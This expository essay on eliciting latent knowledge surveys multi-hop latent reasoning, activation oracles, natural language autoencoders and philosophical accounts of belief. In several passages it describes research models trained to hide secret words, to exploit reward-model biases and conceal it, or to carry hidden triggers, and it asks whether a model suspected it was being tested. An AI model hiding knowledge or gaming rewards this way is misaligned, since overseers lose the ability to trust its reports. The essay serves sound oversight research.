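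All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the new combined questions when they could write out the step through Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could measure the answer probabilities for two of the models, and both gave the correct city about the same probability as a random city from the test set.

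One possible reason is that a network processes its layers in order, so it must look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If the facts were stored in random order and nothing else were wrong, the model should still answer about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in one model by training the first facts into early layers and the second facts into later layers, but the model still failed.

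Accuracy rose above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and also when only the first fact was invented. In one example of the latter, a model learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the language's creator, whom it knew from its original training. It got about 20% of such questions right without writing anything before its answer. Since it knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, that is nearly a third of what one could expect. So models can combine facts that they learned separately, but they don't always do so, even when they have stored both.

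*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on an eight-layer network trained on artificial facts. The training data included every fact alone, but combinations of only some of them. After long training, the network handled new combinations if the second fact had appeared in other combinations during training. If the second fact had appeared only alone, accuracy stayed near chance.

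By layer 5, the activations represented the intermediate item (Hay, in the earlier example). Zhang and colleagues could replace this representation with one taken from a different sentence about the same item, and the network still gave the right final answer. The problem was in the later layers. When the network recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers never learn to look that fact up. Running the data through the same four layers twice, instead of through eight different ones, largely solved the problem, because the layers that had learned the fact could use it on the second pass.

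A probe on the original network could therefore read the intermediate item but not the conclusion, even though the weights store everything needed to draw it.

### Longer chains, and writing them out

Correct answers about real people and places are weaker evidence, because the answer may have been written down somewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because that country often appears near her name. Their test leaves out questions where the name and the answer might have appeared together in training.

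Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, avoids such shortcuts by using numbers to link unrelated facts, as in "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and with four steps every model was at or near chance. (The Gemini model has no setting that turns its written reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with such reasoning as wrong, which can only lower the model's scores, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported and raised them.)

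Later in 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could go further. One set of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a city's airport is named, and the versions differ in how they describe the city:

| How the question describes the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
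|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These figures come from 20 or 50 attempts per question, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are rare, and the older model's at two or three. Subramani suspects Astra does better because it passes information through the same layers more than once, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' result. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence in general.

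Smaller models still struggle with what may be the simplest such task. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt has three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question about one person's birth year. No model reliably beat a random choice among the three years, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the largest models' small advantage.

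Written reasoning changes these results because a model that has written "Hay" can read the name as input and look up Hay's birthplace as easily as if someone had asked for it. Filler text also helps the strongest models. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. The numbers contain no information about the answer, so they can only have helped by giving the model more room to compute. Whether a model "knows" the answer to such a question therefore depends partly on how much filler follows the question.

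### Whose inference it is

If a reporter only reads out what the activations encode, it will miss whatever the predictor could easily conclude but hasn't, as well as beliefs that show only in how the predictor uses its representations. The reporter may therefore have to infer some of the predictor's beliefs, but it risks inferring too much, like a student who skips several chapters of a novel and guesses in the book report what happened in them. This problem is called creative interpretation.

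Some of the models can't directly output where Russ's spouse was born. With one of these models, a reporter might find the spouse's name, "Hay", in the activations, query the model separately for Hay's birthplace, and answer "Showing". This seems harmless, because both facts come from the model and the reporter only combines them. Another reporter might answer "Showing" because several people in Russ's circle were born there. That answer is also right, but the reporter has filled a gap with its own estimate of what is likely.

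The human simulator is an extreme case of this, since it takes nothing from the predictor. Any reporter that is allowed to infer beliefs can drift towards this gradually, and its guesses will mostly be right in simple situations, where training can check its answers. One test is to run the reporter on a copy of the model that never learned Hay's birthplace. If the reporter still answers "Showing", the fact did not come from the model. The test shows where the reporter gets its premises, but it doesn't show whether the model would have drawn the conclusion.

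A reporter can make a logically valid inference and still attribute the wrong belief to the predictor. Suppose the diamond starts in the drawer and the arm moves it, but the predictor has the mistaken rule that the arm always leaves the diamond in the drawer. A reporter that reads S = 0 and K = 1 and applies the correct rule will answer that the diamond is on the pedestal. That is true, but the predictor would have concluded that the diamond is in the drawer. The problem is worse if different parts of a network contradict each other, since in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. A reporter that draws inferences for the predictor has to use the predictor's rules and combine only what the predictor would combine.

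### Possible cut-offs

The strictest cut-off counts a conclusion as known only if the predictor has computed it on this input. Investigators can test this with probes and interventions, and the reporter doesn't have to infer anything. This cut-off also covers the central worry in ELK, because a predictor that correctly forecasts faked footage by predicting the fakery has computed that the footage will be faked. But it excludes conclusions that the predictor could draw as soon as it needed them. For example, if Cywiński and colleagues' model doesn't retrieve the user's gender while refusing to state it, its denial would be honest by this standard.

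A looser rule also counts whatever is one step away, such as one more layer or one more lookup. The predictor for the arm camera would then know where the diamond is, since a single further layer could compute S XOR K. But the size of a step depends on the width of the layer. With 20 arms that can each move the diamond, D is 1 if S + K₁ + … + K₂₀ is odd. One layer of 21 units, which switch on when the sum reaches 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 21, is enough to settle this:

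D = u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − … + u₂₁

A person would take 20 steps. The rule also can't be that the predictor knows everything one step from what it already knows, because applying that rule repeatedly would bring back logical omniscience. We have to count steps from what the predictor has actually computed, and so accept that it can know something without knowing the immediate consequences.

An overseer can also do part of the work by choosing which questions to ask. Answering "Is 89 a factor of 8,633?" takes one division, while finding the factors by trying the primes in order takes 24. An overseer who asks about each prime in turn is doing the search, and will get the factors even from a model that answers every question in one step.

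The third option is to count what the predictor can work out with its own weights and its normal computation budget. This is close to Soysal's definition, but it differs from Hongler and colleagues' implicit knowledge, which counts what any outside algorithm can extract within a budget. If a language model normally writes a page of reasoning before it acts, its budget would include that page. The models in the Russ experiment would then know both where Hay was born and where Russ's spouse was born. If they had to act at once, they would know only where Hay was born. This cut-off suits an overseer who wants to know what a system might act on, because anything the system can work out in time could affect what it does.

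This standard is harder to apply to a predictor that can't be asked questions. An investigator could add an imaginary camera inside the drawer and see whether the predictor forecasts a diamond there. If the network has no weights that combine S with K, it will fail, and by this standard it doesn't know where the diamond is, although by the one-step rule it does. If it forecasts correctly, it may have drawn the conclusion only because the camera was added. What the predictor had already computed at the time of an earlier answer matters more for judging whether that answer was evasive.

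A computation budget also needs a required success rate. GPT-6 Astra has the same computation on every attempt at the question that starts from Einstein's birthplace, but it answers correctly one time in five.

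## Knowledge in weights and knowledge in activations

"The predictor knows what is going on" can mean that it has computed that this diamond is gone, which is knowledge in its activations, or that it has learned how cameras can be fooled, which is knowledge in its weights. In the toy predictor, the weight on unit t holds the second kind of knowledge, because it makes the network forecast a diamond on the screen whenever a fake is up.

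An experimenter can change the activations without changing the weights, or the reverse. Suppose the diamond is gone and the fake is up. Setting t to 0 makes the predictor forecast an empty pedestal, as it would if there were no fake. Setting the weight on t to 0 produces the same forecast, but unit t still registers the fake. At the next vault with a fake, the network recomputes its activations, which undoes the change to t, but the change to the weight remains and makes that forecast wrong too.

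Philosophers similarly distinguish occurrent from dispositional belief. A belief is occurrent while a person is actively thinking of it, as when someone looking for an umbrella thinks that it is raining. A dispositional belief is one a person holds without thinking of it. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and would say so if woken and asked.

The comparison with networks is only rough. Weights also store particular facts, such as the one about Paris, so they differ from activations in being independent of the current input, not in being general. Having a disposition to form a belief is also different from having the belief. The toy predictor's weights would lead it to compute d = 0 for many plans it has never seen, but it doesn't already believe that the diamonds in those vaults are gone.

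### Facts in the weights

Much of the basic work on how language models store facts dates from before 2025. These models alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. Given activations x, such a layer outputs

f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + …

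The keys kᵢ and values vᵢ are weights. The function f passes on strong matches and suppresses weak ones. If the input x matches a key for "the Eiffel Tower is in", the layer adds a value that makes "Paris" more likely.

This picture suggests a way to edit a single fact. A method called ROME treats a matrix of weights W as a table that returns Wk for the key k. To make it return a new value v\* for the key k\*, the simplest change is

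W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*·k\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives v\*, and any key at right angles to k\* returns the same value as before. Keys that partly overlap with k\* change too, so an edit about one landmark can affect similar ones. (ROME adds a correction that protects common keys.)

Researchers have used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They add noise to the subject's name until the model loses the answer, then restore one internal state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a model to change a fact. For 652 facts known by the language model GPT-J, the success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where tracing located the fact. The related editing methods ROME and MEMIT worked well in early and middle layers even when tracing located the fact in other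 layers. The result held for other models, datasets, and methods of locating and editing facts.

In the toy predictor, for example, we could stop fakes from affecting the forecast by setting the weight on t to 0, or by changing the earlier weights so that t is always 0. Both edits produce the same forecasts, but only the first leaves the network able to detect fakes. So a successful edit doesn't show where the network stored a fact, or even which fact the edit removed. This matters for ELK because a reporter that reads t would report the fake after the first edit but miss it after the second.

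Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and John Morris and colleagues estimated a total capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in 2025. At 2 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. With the rounded activations considered earlier, one position in one layer holds at most 65,536 bits, so 1,000 positions in that layer could hold only about 0.4% of what the weights can. Someone who reads activations at this scale will therefore see only a small part of what the model has learned, whatever the input.

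Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. The models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions. We would expect someone who believes that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza to answer both kinds of question. Like the reversal curse, this suggests that a model's weights can give it one of the dispositions that make up a belief without the others.

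### Reading the state or learning the rules

In the detailed version of Christiano and colleagues' setup, the predictor first computes a latent state for one plan and its footage. The reporter receives this state and the question, but not the predictor's weights. This suits the question "Is the diamond still there?", because the answer depends on the plan, while the weights are the same for every plan. The reporter does need some general knowledge of how the predictor's latent states correspond to human concepts, but it learns this during its own training.

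A separate proposal from the same research programme, imitative generalization, aims at the knowledge that a network would normally keep in its weights. Instead of training a network to predict the footage and then questioning it, developers search for an addition z to people's own picture of the world that lets people predict the footage well. A simple version of the score for z is

log₂ P(z) + Σ log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

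Here P(z) is how plausible people find z, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they give, assuming z, to the footage yᵢ that followed plan xᵢ. A network learns to imitate these judgments so that the search can try many candidates for z.

Suppose the developers have 1,000 past plans with footage, split evenly among the four cases of the toy vault. People can tell from a plan whether the diamond leaves and whether an image goes up in front of the camera, but they don't know what the image does. When the diamond stays, they correctly expect to see it. When it leaves, they give a probability of 1/2 to seeing a diamond anyway, which lowers their score by 1 bit in each of 500 cases. The note "an image in front of the camera looks like a diamond" recovers those 500 bits. If people thought the note had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, accepting it would lower the score by about 20 bits, for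 a net gain of about 480 bits. The owner can then apply the note to new plans.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains that overseers might want access to everything their models know because, without it, they may not understand the consequences of a suggestion that looks good. The method looks for rules that predict as well as an existing network does. The network may use different rules, so the method doesn't reveal what the network has learned.

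The search can also find a z that predicts well but doesn't help the owner. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best z might not use concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" at all. People would then have rules that predict the footage extremely well but would not know how to use them to find out whether the diamond is there. They would again face the original problem of translating an unfamiliar description of the world into human terms.

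### Models that answer questions about activations

Karvonen and colleagues built activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. After the oracle's second layer, the experimenters add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

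h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The training data had about a million examples. The oracles answered questions about a target's instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. None of the examples used activations from a fine-tuned target.

They could still recover some facts that fine-tuning had put into a target's weights. When the target read only "My name is" and the name of an invented person, oracles for three open models correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. This works only if reading the name makes the target retrieve the fact from its weights. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the oracle failed to detect the fact, or that the target never retrieved it because the prompt didn't require it.

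Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. The oracles found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. They found the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. The secret word comes from the model's weights and the encoded instruction comes from the prompt, so both kinds of hidden knowledge can show up in activations.

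An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the activation doesn't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words.

### Where the answer came from

An oracle is itself a language model, so it may already know the answer. It may also reconstruct the target's prompt from the activations and answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. In either case, a correct answer may not reveal anything the target knew.

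*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that common tests don't rule out these possibilities. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a trained reader of activations averaged 64% with one model and 61% with another. The same models scored 64% and 68% when they received only the text.

They then used invented people with invented attributes, and varied whether the target, the reader or both had learned the facts. These are the results for the trained reader across six attributes:

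| Target has learned the facts | Reader has learned the facts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0% |
| yes | yes | 15–33% |
| no | yes | 12–45% |

A faithful reader should do well in the first two rows and have nothing to report in the last. When this reader knew the facts itself, it did about as well whether or not the target knew them. The first row is weaker evidence against the reader than it looks, because the reader would have had to produce invented words it had never learned. The result in the last row is harder to explain away, although lucky guesses may account for part of it.

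Karvonen and colleagues paired invented people with real foods and sports, shuffled so that the names gave no hint of the answer. The oracles had never learned these facts, so the improvement from 5% to 14% is some evidence that the oracles read them from the activations.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, made a cleaner comparison. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, one to hide the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", and gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words. For each of the four models, a single reader, trained only on the original model, described the activations of all three copies. Where the copies' text was identical, the reader named a copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text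 and the reader were the same, so the difference must come from the activations.

Their readers came from natural language autoencoders, a method introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild it from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't require correct answers to questions about the activations. The descriptions still contain many false claims about the text the target model is processing. Deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to determine whether any single claim is true.

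Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that had learned about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had also learned to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The reader's descriptions of the model's activations sometimes named the study, even for general prompts. But the reader had started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained the study, and it was hard to rule out that the descriptions drew on the reader's own knowledge.

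Such a description shows that the model has learned about the study, because the reader's weights inherited the fact from the model's weights. It is weaker evidence that the model's knowledge of the study was active when the model put chocolate in a recipe. Readers trained on a later layer named specific biases but didn't mention reward models. This suggests that the activations did matter, because the difference is hard to explain if the descriptions came only from the reader's weights.

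*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) recommends asking an oracle the same question several times. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. In the roughly one-fifth of cases where at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the answers were correct. Keeping only these answers improves reliability but doesn't identify their source, since an oracle strongly biased toward one answer will also give it consistently.

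### Facts that arrive with the input

Suppose the prompt states that a fake image fools this type of camera. The fact is general, and the model may use it just as it would use one in its weights, but the model has it only in its activations while processing this prompt. If the prompt instead contains records of 20 vaults, the model may work out the rule from them, but what it has learned is still only in its activations.

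Christiano and colleagues consider a stronger version, in which a predictor trains a small model of the objects in a scene while it processes a single input. That inner model can have latent knowledge too, and the reporter would need a new translator for each inner model. As a shortcut, the reporter might train a translator that gives the answers a human would give, which recreates the human simulator for the inner model. They suggest identifying the inner model and having people apply ELK to it directly.

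A predictor that reasons in writing might use its scratchpad to run an algorithm that builds up knowledge the predictor itself doesn't have. Christiano and colleagues would then need to elicit knowledge from both the predictor's inner model and the algorithm on the scratchpad. Reading the scratchpad is enough only if people can understand what is on it.

Retrieved documents raise the question of whether a model can know something stored outside it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. By the same reasoning, a model with constant access to a database would have dispositional beliefs about what the database contains. But until the model retrieves a document, the facts in it may be in neither the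 model's weights nor its activations. In that case, a reporter that reads only the model will miss them.

### Which knowledge the overseer needs

To decide whether to carry out a plan, the vault's owner needs to know what the predictor has computed about this diamond, so the reporter must read everything that depends on the current input, including any inner models and notes. The predictor's knowledge of how cameras can be fooled is not evidence that this plan fools one.

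The timing of knowledge also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6, while writing its responses, suspected that it was being tested. They point out that asking it afterwards would let it combine clues that it had not combined at the time. They expect a reader that sees only a single activation to have less opportunity to add such inferences, though the reader can still make things up.

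The knowledge in the weights matters when the overseer has to decide whether to use the predictor at all. A model with a hidden trigger may compute nothing unusual until the trigger appears, so even honest reports on every ordinary input would not reveal the danger. In the toy vault, we can find the general rule about fakes by running all four cases and reading the units in each, but nobody can run every possible input through a real network.

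## Knowledge, true belief or credence as the target

An honest reporter passes on the predictor's mistakes, but nobody can know something false. The state that ELK aims to elicit may therefore be belief, which can be false, or credence, which comes in degrees, rather than knowledge.

### Definitions of knowledge, applied to language models

Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged this definition in 1963 with cases where someone has a true belief and a good reason for it but is right only by luck. For example, John sees what looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is actually looking at a dog, but there happens to be a sheep behind it that he can't see.

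The same can happen in the vault with the arm, where D = S XOR K. Suppose the diamond starts on the pedestal and stays there (S = 1, K = 0), but a usually reliable predictor misreads both values (S = 0, K = 1). It correctly concludes that the diamond will be on the pedestal, but only because its two errors cancel. The reporter should answer "yes" whether or not this counts as knowledge. An overseer who also asks where the diamond started will discover one of the errors if the reporter passes on the predictor's belief.

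Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical definitions into conditions on a language model, and asked philosophers and computer scientists whether they agreed with informal versions of them:

| Knowledge as | What the model needs | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in a truth and in all that follows from it, and no belief that rules it out | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
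| Justified true belief | High confidence in a truth, with a rationale that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic concept | The fact is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | High confidence in a truth, for reasons that aim only at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | As for true belief, but only probably, and only for relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

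These definitions can disagree about a single fact. Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by the true-belief definition the model doesn't know that they are. But it could also explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals despite their eggs, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that it has a justified true belief. (The contradiction may not be real, since people also say that birds fly without meaning penguins.)

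The survey had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. When asked whether current language models know anything, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, compared with 34% and 31% of the computer scientists. More respondents in both groups thought such models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. These are opinions about the models of 2024 from volunteers recruited mainly through mailing lists. The questionnaire's description of true belief also left out the condition about consequences, which may have affected the answers.

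The two most popular definitions of knowledge both depend on how the model came to its belief. A reporter doesn't need to determine this to report the belief.

### Why the target may be belief

Many people who work on ELK therefore take belief as the target. Friedl and colleagues count the problem as solved if training produces a capable system that honestly reports its beliefs. One practical reason is that an overseer needs to know about the predictor's errors. The vault uses the predictor's forecasts to choose its plans, so a bad plan may have got the best rating because of a misreading. A reporter that silently corrected the misreading would hide this.

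Requiring the reported beliefs to be true would also make the reporter's task much larger, because it would have to check the predictor's conclusions against the world. For difficult questions, this means doing science, and somebody would then have to check the reporter's findings.

One could object that the vault's owner wants to know about the diamond, not about the predictor's opinion of it. A reporter that had more accurate beliefs about the diamond than the predictor would be more useful to the owner. But it would in effect be a second predictor, and the owner would then need a way to elicit the reporter's beliefs.

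A proposal on the Alignment Forum distinguishes three levels of the problem. The easiest is eliciting latent beliefs, which means asking questions people already know how to ask and getting answers that reflect what the predictor believes, whether or not it is true. Eliciting latent information also requires the answers to be complete, or at least to come with a warning when they leave something out. Eliciting latent knowledge, in the strict sense, adds a guarantee that the beliefs are true.

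To see what completeness adds, suppose the vault holds a lump of jade in 1763, a century before anyone discovered that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, and the predictor predicts that a process will turn it into nephrite. If the owner asks whether the jade will still be there, a reporter that only elicits beliefs will say "yes". A complete reporter would also account for how people might later refine the word. The answer would be "no" if "jade" came to mean only jadeite, and "yes" if it came to mean only nephrite, so the reporter would warn the owner that "yes" leaves out details for which the owner has no concepts.

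The reporter should not simply adopt the refined meaning. Suppose people who call moonshine "water" ask whether their bottle of water is still in the vault, after a thief has replaced it with real water. A reporter that used the refined meaning would answer "yes", and the people would wrongly conclude that their moonshine was still there.

Narrow elicitation is closest to the first grade. The warning in the second grade is attractive, but the reporter would have to judge which refinements of a word are plausible, because almost any word has some refinement that would change an answer. The warning would also appear more often as the predictor's concepts diverged from people's, and an overseer who sees it can do little but reject the plan.

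### What makes a state a belief

Economists can find out what people believe by paying them. Suppose someone states a probability x for an event and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If the person's credence is p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

The slope of this in x is 2(p − x), so the person does best by stating x = p. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this method fails for language models, which can't receive the money and may not want it. But investigators can examine and edit a model's internal states, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for something that meets their standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

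They require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. The requirement applies only to subjects on which the model ought to be right, just as someone learning an unknown language would start with talk about chairs in the room rather than monetary policy. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on falsehoods might reasonably believe them, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

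The accuracy requirement serves only to find the representation, so it doesn't conflict with wanting a reporter that passes on the model's errors. Uniformity would then let an investigator read the representation where the model may be wrong. There is some evidence against a strong form of uniformity. In experiments that Herrmann and Levinstein cite, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was different for statements containing "not". They accept that uniformity is partly a demand that the representation be useful to people. A model could presumably have beliefs in a different code for every subject, but investigators would struggle to read them.

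Coherence means that credences roughly obey the laws of probability and don't change when a statement is reworded. An investigator can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

To test whether a model uses a belief, an investigator could push its activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood and ask it what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the belief. But a belief's effect on what the model says also depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one will say different things, even though both achieve their goals better with true beliefs.

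Even a state that carries the right content may not be a belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that investigators have to identify both a proposition and the model's attitude to it. The concepts *kill* and *humans* can be active in a network whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model that represents a war may believe that the war has happened, have it as a goal, or suppose it to work out what would follow.

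This distinction matters in the vault because the predictor evaluates many plans that the vault will never carry out. When it computes d = 0 for one of them, the result means that the diamond would be gone if the vault carried out the plan, not that it is gone now. A reporter that left out the "if" would report the right content but misstate the predictor's attitude, presenting a conditional prediction as a belief about the actual diamond.

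Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal. One system would list another's attitudes over time, such as a chess program's goal of winning and its credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. The list would have to be selective, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows generalized attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. Present methods are far from producing such a log. For instance, it isn't obvious how to extend probes from belief to goals or probabilities.

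### Tacit knowledge

A weaker state than belief might be enough to explain much of what a model does. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a structure inside the system that guides its behaviour, even if the system contains no explicit statement of the rule. Behaving in line with the rule is not enough. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, while its internal processing follows at most one of them.

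Davies set three conditions:

1. The inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. When several inputs and outputs involve the same fact, a common mechanism inside the system connects them.
3. Inputs that involve the same fact share some property that makes this mechanism process them.

In the vault with the arm, the predictor with a unit d meets the second condition, because every plan that leaves the diamond on the pedestal affects the forecast through that unit. The lookup table doesn't meet the condition, because it has a separate unit for each combination of inputs.

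Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition, because a network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that activations for similar meanings only need to be close together, since this can lead the network to process them in the same way. Budding cites the ROME experiments on GPT-J as evidence that language models meet the second condition. After researchers edited the stored location of the Eiffel Tower, the model usually gave the new location for reworded prompts too, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same.

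Budding acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary, partly because edits can succeed at layers other than the one where tracing locates the fact. There is also reason to doubt that the edited state is a belief. Chalmers notes that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome presumably would. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in a stronger sense, and uses the concept mainly to explain behaviour.

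### Other observers' beliefs

A reporter also has to distinguish the AI's own beliefs from the beliefs it attributes to others. In *Two Challenges for ELK*, Derek Shiller calls this the right representation challenge. An AI that protects a diamond may keep track of what a thief believes, what a guard believes, and what other AI systems with access to the same sensors would conclude. If one of these observers is usually right, a reporter might learn to read the AI's model of that observer instead of the AI's own beliefs.

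A reporter that reads another agent's belief can be harder to detect than the human simulator. Suppose the toy predictor has a unit g for whether a guard believes that the diamond is there, and the guard can check a scale under the pedestal, whose reading an image doesn't change. The guard is right in all four rows of the table, so even a complete set of correct labels can't distinguish a reporter that reads g from one that reads d. The two reporters would give different answers only if a thief left a fake of the right weight. Interventions could separate g from d, just as they could separate d from the unit that tracks an onlooker's words.

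Shiller also considers an AI made up of several sub-agents, each with its own beliefs. A reporter might do well in training by reading whichever sub-agent usually agrees with the whole, much as someone might predict the US Senate's decisions by asking one senator with a decisive vote. This would stop working once a different senator's vote became decisive.

Combining the sub-agents' beliefs isn't straightforward either. Suppose three sub-agents have these beliefs about the vault with the arm:

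| | Diamond starts on the pedestal | Arm moves it | Diamond ends on the pedestal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Sub-agent 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Sub-agent 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | yes |

Each sub-agent's beliefs are consistent, but the majority answers to the separate questions are that the diamond starts in the drawer, stays where it is and ends up on the pedestal. A reporter that gave the majority answer to each question would describe a sequence of events that no sub-agent believes and that can't occur.

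### Honesty as the most probable answer

Friedl and colleagues set all these difficulties aside by assuming that the system has a single subjective model of the world. They represent this as a causal model, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its causes. A second causal model describes how the world really is. Suppose someone asks about a variable Y, and the system has observed o. Answering "Y = a" is truthful if a is the actual value of Y. It is honest if

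P_system(Y = a | o) ≥ P_system(Y = y | o) for every possible value y

where P_system is the probability according to the system's own model. An honest system therefore names the value it considers most probable.

A football referee can be honest but wrong for two reasons. One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats their call when they happen to be wrong. He doesn't have enough information. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks someone has bribed them, so he ignores a correct report. He has the information, but his model of the world is bad.

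Honest answers are always truthful if the observations settle the answer, so that the correct value has probability 1 in the true causal model, and the system is capable enough. For the second condition, Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about systems that do nearly as well as possible under every change to the probabilities in their environment. If such a system's expected reward is always within δ of the best possible, the probabilities in its causal model differ from the true ones by at most a constant times δ. The system therefore gives the correct answer a probability of at least 1 − cδ, for some constant c. If cδ is less than 1/2, the correct answer is the most probable one, and naming it is both honest and truthful.

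This holds for almost all environments in which the system's answers affect only its reward and no single way of answering is best under all conditions. In the toy vault, the starting state and the plan determine whether the diamond is there, so a capable enough predictor that is honest about D will also be truthful about it. A system that sees only the camera feed will sometimes be honest but wrong, because the screen can show a diamond when the vault has none.

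### The impossibility theorem

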